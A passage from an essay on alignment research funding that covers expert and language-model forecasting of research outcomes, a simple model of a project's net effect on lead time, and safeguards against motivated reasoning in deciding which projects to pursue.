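| Overall | 24 AI | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| Effectiveness | 19 human | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness | 24 AI | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |

The AI's ideas were rated higher than the human ones at first, but their ratings fell much more once people had tried them. Experts predicted the average effectiveness of the human ideas almost exactly, but had essentially no success predicting which ones would be effective. The second result matters more to a funder, who has to choose between ideas.

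With so few projects, the true correlations could be quite different from the measured ones. For the overall rating of human ideas, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which lowers any correlation between two sets of ratings. The study is therefore weak evidence that experts have no foresight, but good evidence against relying on small differences in their scores.

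The reviewers' comments suggest why the first ratings were so poor. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and rated how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and results that applied too narrowly. Funders of alignment research are likely to make the same mistake when they rate how much a proposal would help if it succeeded.

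### Language models that predict results

Choosing between two ideas might be easier than rating one. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules.

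Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of competing methods and let it search older papers. It picked the winner in 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs. At least one method in every new pair had appeared after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have remembered the result. Without this training, leading models of the time did no better than chance.

Human experts didn't beat chance either. The team gave 45 of the harder pairs to 25 researchers, in groups of five who knew the topic. The majority of each group was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). With only 45 pairs, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, which is less time than a careful funder would take. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 69 per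 cent expected if all five had guessed at random.

Newer work suggests that a much smaller model can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on most of them. It reached 77.1 per cent accuracy on the rest, compared with 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without such training. The researchers left out pairs whose results were very close, which made the test easier than many real choices. The ideas in the main test came from the same years as those in the training set, so the test partly measured knowledge of an era's trends, whereas a funder needs predictions about later ideas.

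The test by Wen, Si and colleagues on unpublished projects comes closer to that. Their system was right 63.6 per cent of the time on 35 ideas whose results had never appeared online. Today's leading models are more capable than any in these studies and might do better.

The largest improvement came from training on past results, which may matter because experts read many papers but rarely write down a prediction and then find out whether it was right. The trained models in effect did this thousands of times.

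Training the models to explain their predictions was less successful. When Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning as well as the results, its accuracy fell from 77 to 48 per cent. Mule and colleagues reached 71 per cent with explanations, using a different method. For now, funders who want the most accurate predictions have to use models that don't explain them.

### Predicting success without predicting benefit

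All of these studies predict whether research will succeed, in the sense of getting citations or beating another method. A project's effect on alignment is a different matter, and the V model shows why. Let *s* be the chance that the research works at all. The expected effect on lead time is then

V = s × (pA·a − pK·k·(1 − r))

Since *s* can't be negative, it changes the size of the expected effect but never the sign. If the lie detector would have an effect of −0.6 months once it worked, a better forecast that raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.9 raises the expected harm from 0.18 to 0.54 months. Even if a perfect forecaster had told Christiano's team in 2017 that RLHF would work on language models, people would still be arguing about whether it was good for alignment.

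Alignment uses often need more assurance than commercial ones, so a method that only partly works may be useful only commercially. A forecast of how well a method will work can therefore help predict whether its net effect will be good or bad.

A funder could also ask for forecasts of events that are more closely related to the sign and can be checked later. For example, will a company report using the method within three years? Will another group publish the same result within 18 months? How much will the method add to a model's score on general benchmarks? The answers bear on *pK*, *r* and *k*. If the funder recorded a probability for each question with every grant, it would know within a few years whether its forecasts were any good, and it could use the record to train people or models.

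Such questions would not settle *a*, the benefit to alignment, because that depends on how people eventually align AI, as proponents of waiting argue. But funders now guess all of these quantities, and they could learn to guess most of them better.

### Motivated reasoning and safeguards against it

The people who know a project in the most detail are usually the ones who want to do it. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet. People can therefore argue that its net effect is good or bad, and they will tend to conclude that their own work is good.

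Slightly more optimistic estimates, which nobody could prove wrong, can change V from negative to positive. The published lie detector had a V of −0.6 months, based on a 20 per cent chance that people would use it for alignment. Raising that chance to 35 per cent gives a V of +0.3 months. Leaving it at 20 per cent, but raising the chance that others would have found the result anyway from 50 to 70 per cent, gives +0.1 months.

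Reputation adds to the temptation. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that many disputes about alignment and capabilities are really about whether someone is a good person for doing the work. If so, a researcher who admits that a project mainly helps capabilities risks being seen as a bad person as well as technically mistaken. Judging research by the researcher's aims makes this worse, because it ties the assessment of the project to the character of the person doing it.

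Appeals to conscience probably won't be enough. When Soares asked people to stop pushing capabilities forward, a commenter objected that readers would see their own contribution as a small, regrettable side effect of useful work, and none would recognise themselves as the villain.

Harmful projects can go ahead even if nobody is biased, because it takes only one researcher who misjudges a project to carry it out. Suppose ten researchers independently and honestly estimate the effect of a project that would actually shorten lead time by 0.6 months, and their errors have a standard deviation of one month. Each has about a 27 per cent chance of thinking the project is good, and the chance that at least one of them does is 96 per cent.

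Outside criticism helps with both problems. If a project needs the support of two of three independent judges, each as fallible as the researchers above, the chance of approving this harmful project falls from 27 to 18 per cent. The chance of approving one that would gain 0.6 months rises from 73 to 82 per cent. Requiring all three to agree would block nearly all harmful projects, but also more than 60 per cent of good ones.

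The gain is smaller if the judges share a theory of alignment, since they tend to make the same mistakes. A funder should therefore include at least one critic who expects alignment to come by a different route. The results from the NIH and from Si and colleagues suggest that such critics won't predict a project's value well, but they have less to gain from the project, so they can still correct for bias.

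Another safeguard is to decide before the work starts which results the group will publish. Once a team has an impressive result, its members' careers and friendships depend on showing it to people. Si and colleagues registered their hypotheses before their study began, so that they couldn't adjust them to fit the data. Similarly, the group building the lie detector might agree in advance that if training on the detector's scores raises a model's results on general tests by more than a set amount, two named outsiders will decide whether to release the code.

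Such a policy covers only the dangers the group thought of. A limit on benchmark gains, for example, would have allowed the work on induction heads.

Secrecy also limits criticism. MIRI's caution about agent foundations may have kept useful ideas from capabilities researchers, but it also hid the work from people who could have found mistakes in it or shown that the secrecy was unnecessary. A group can avoid most of this problem by choosing a few outside readers at the start and showing them everything, including the results it decides to withhold.
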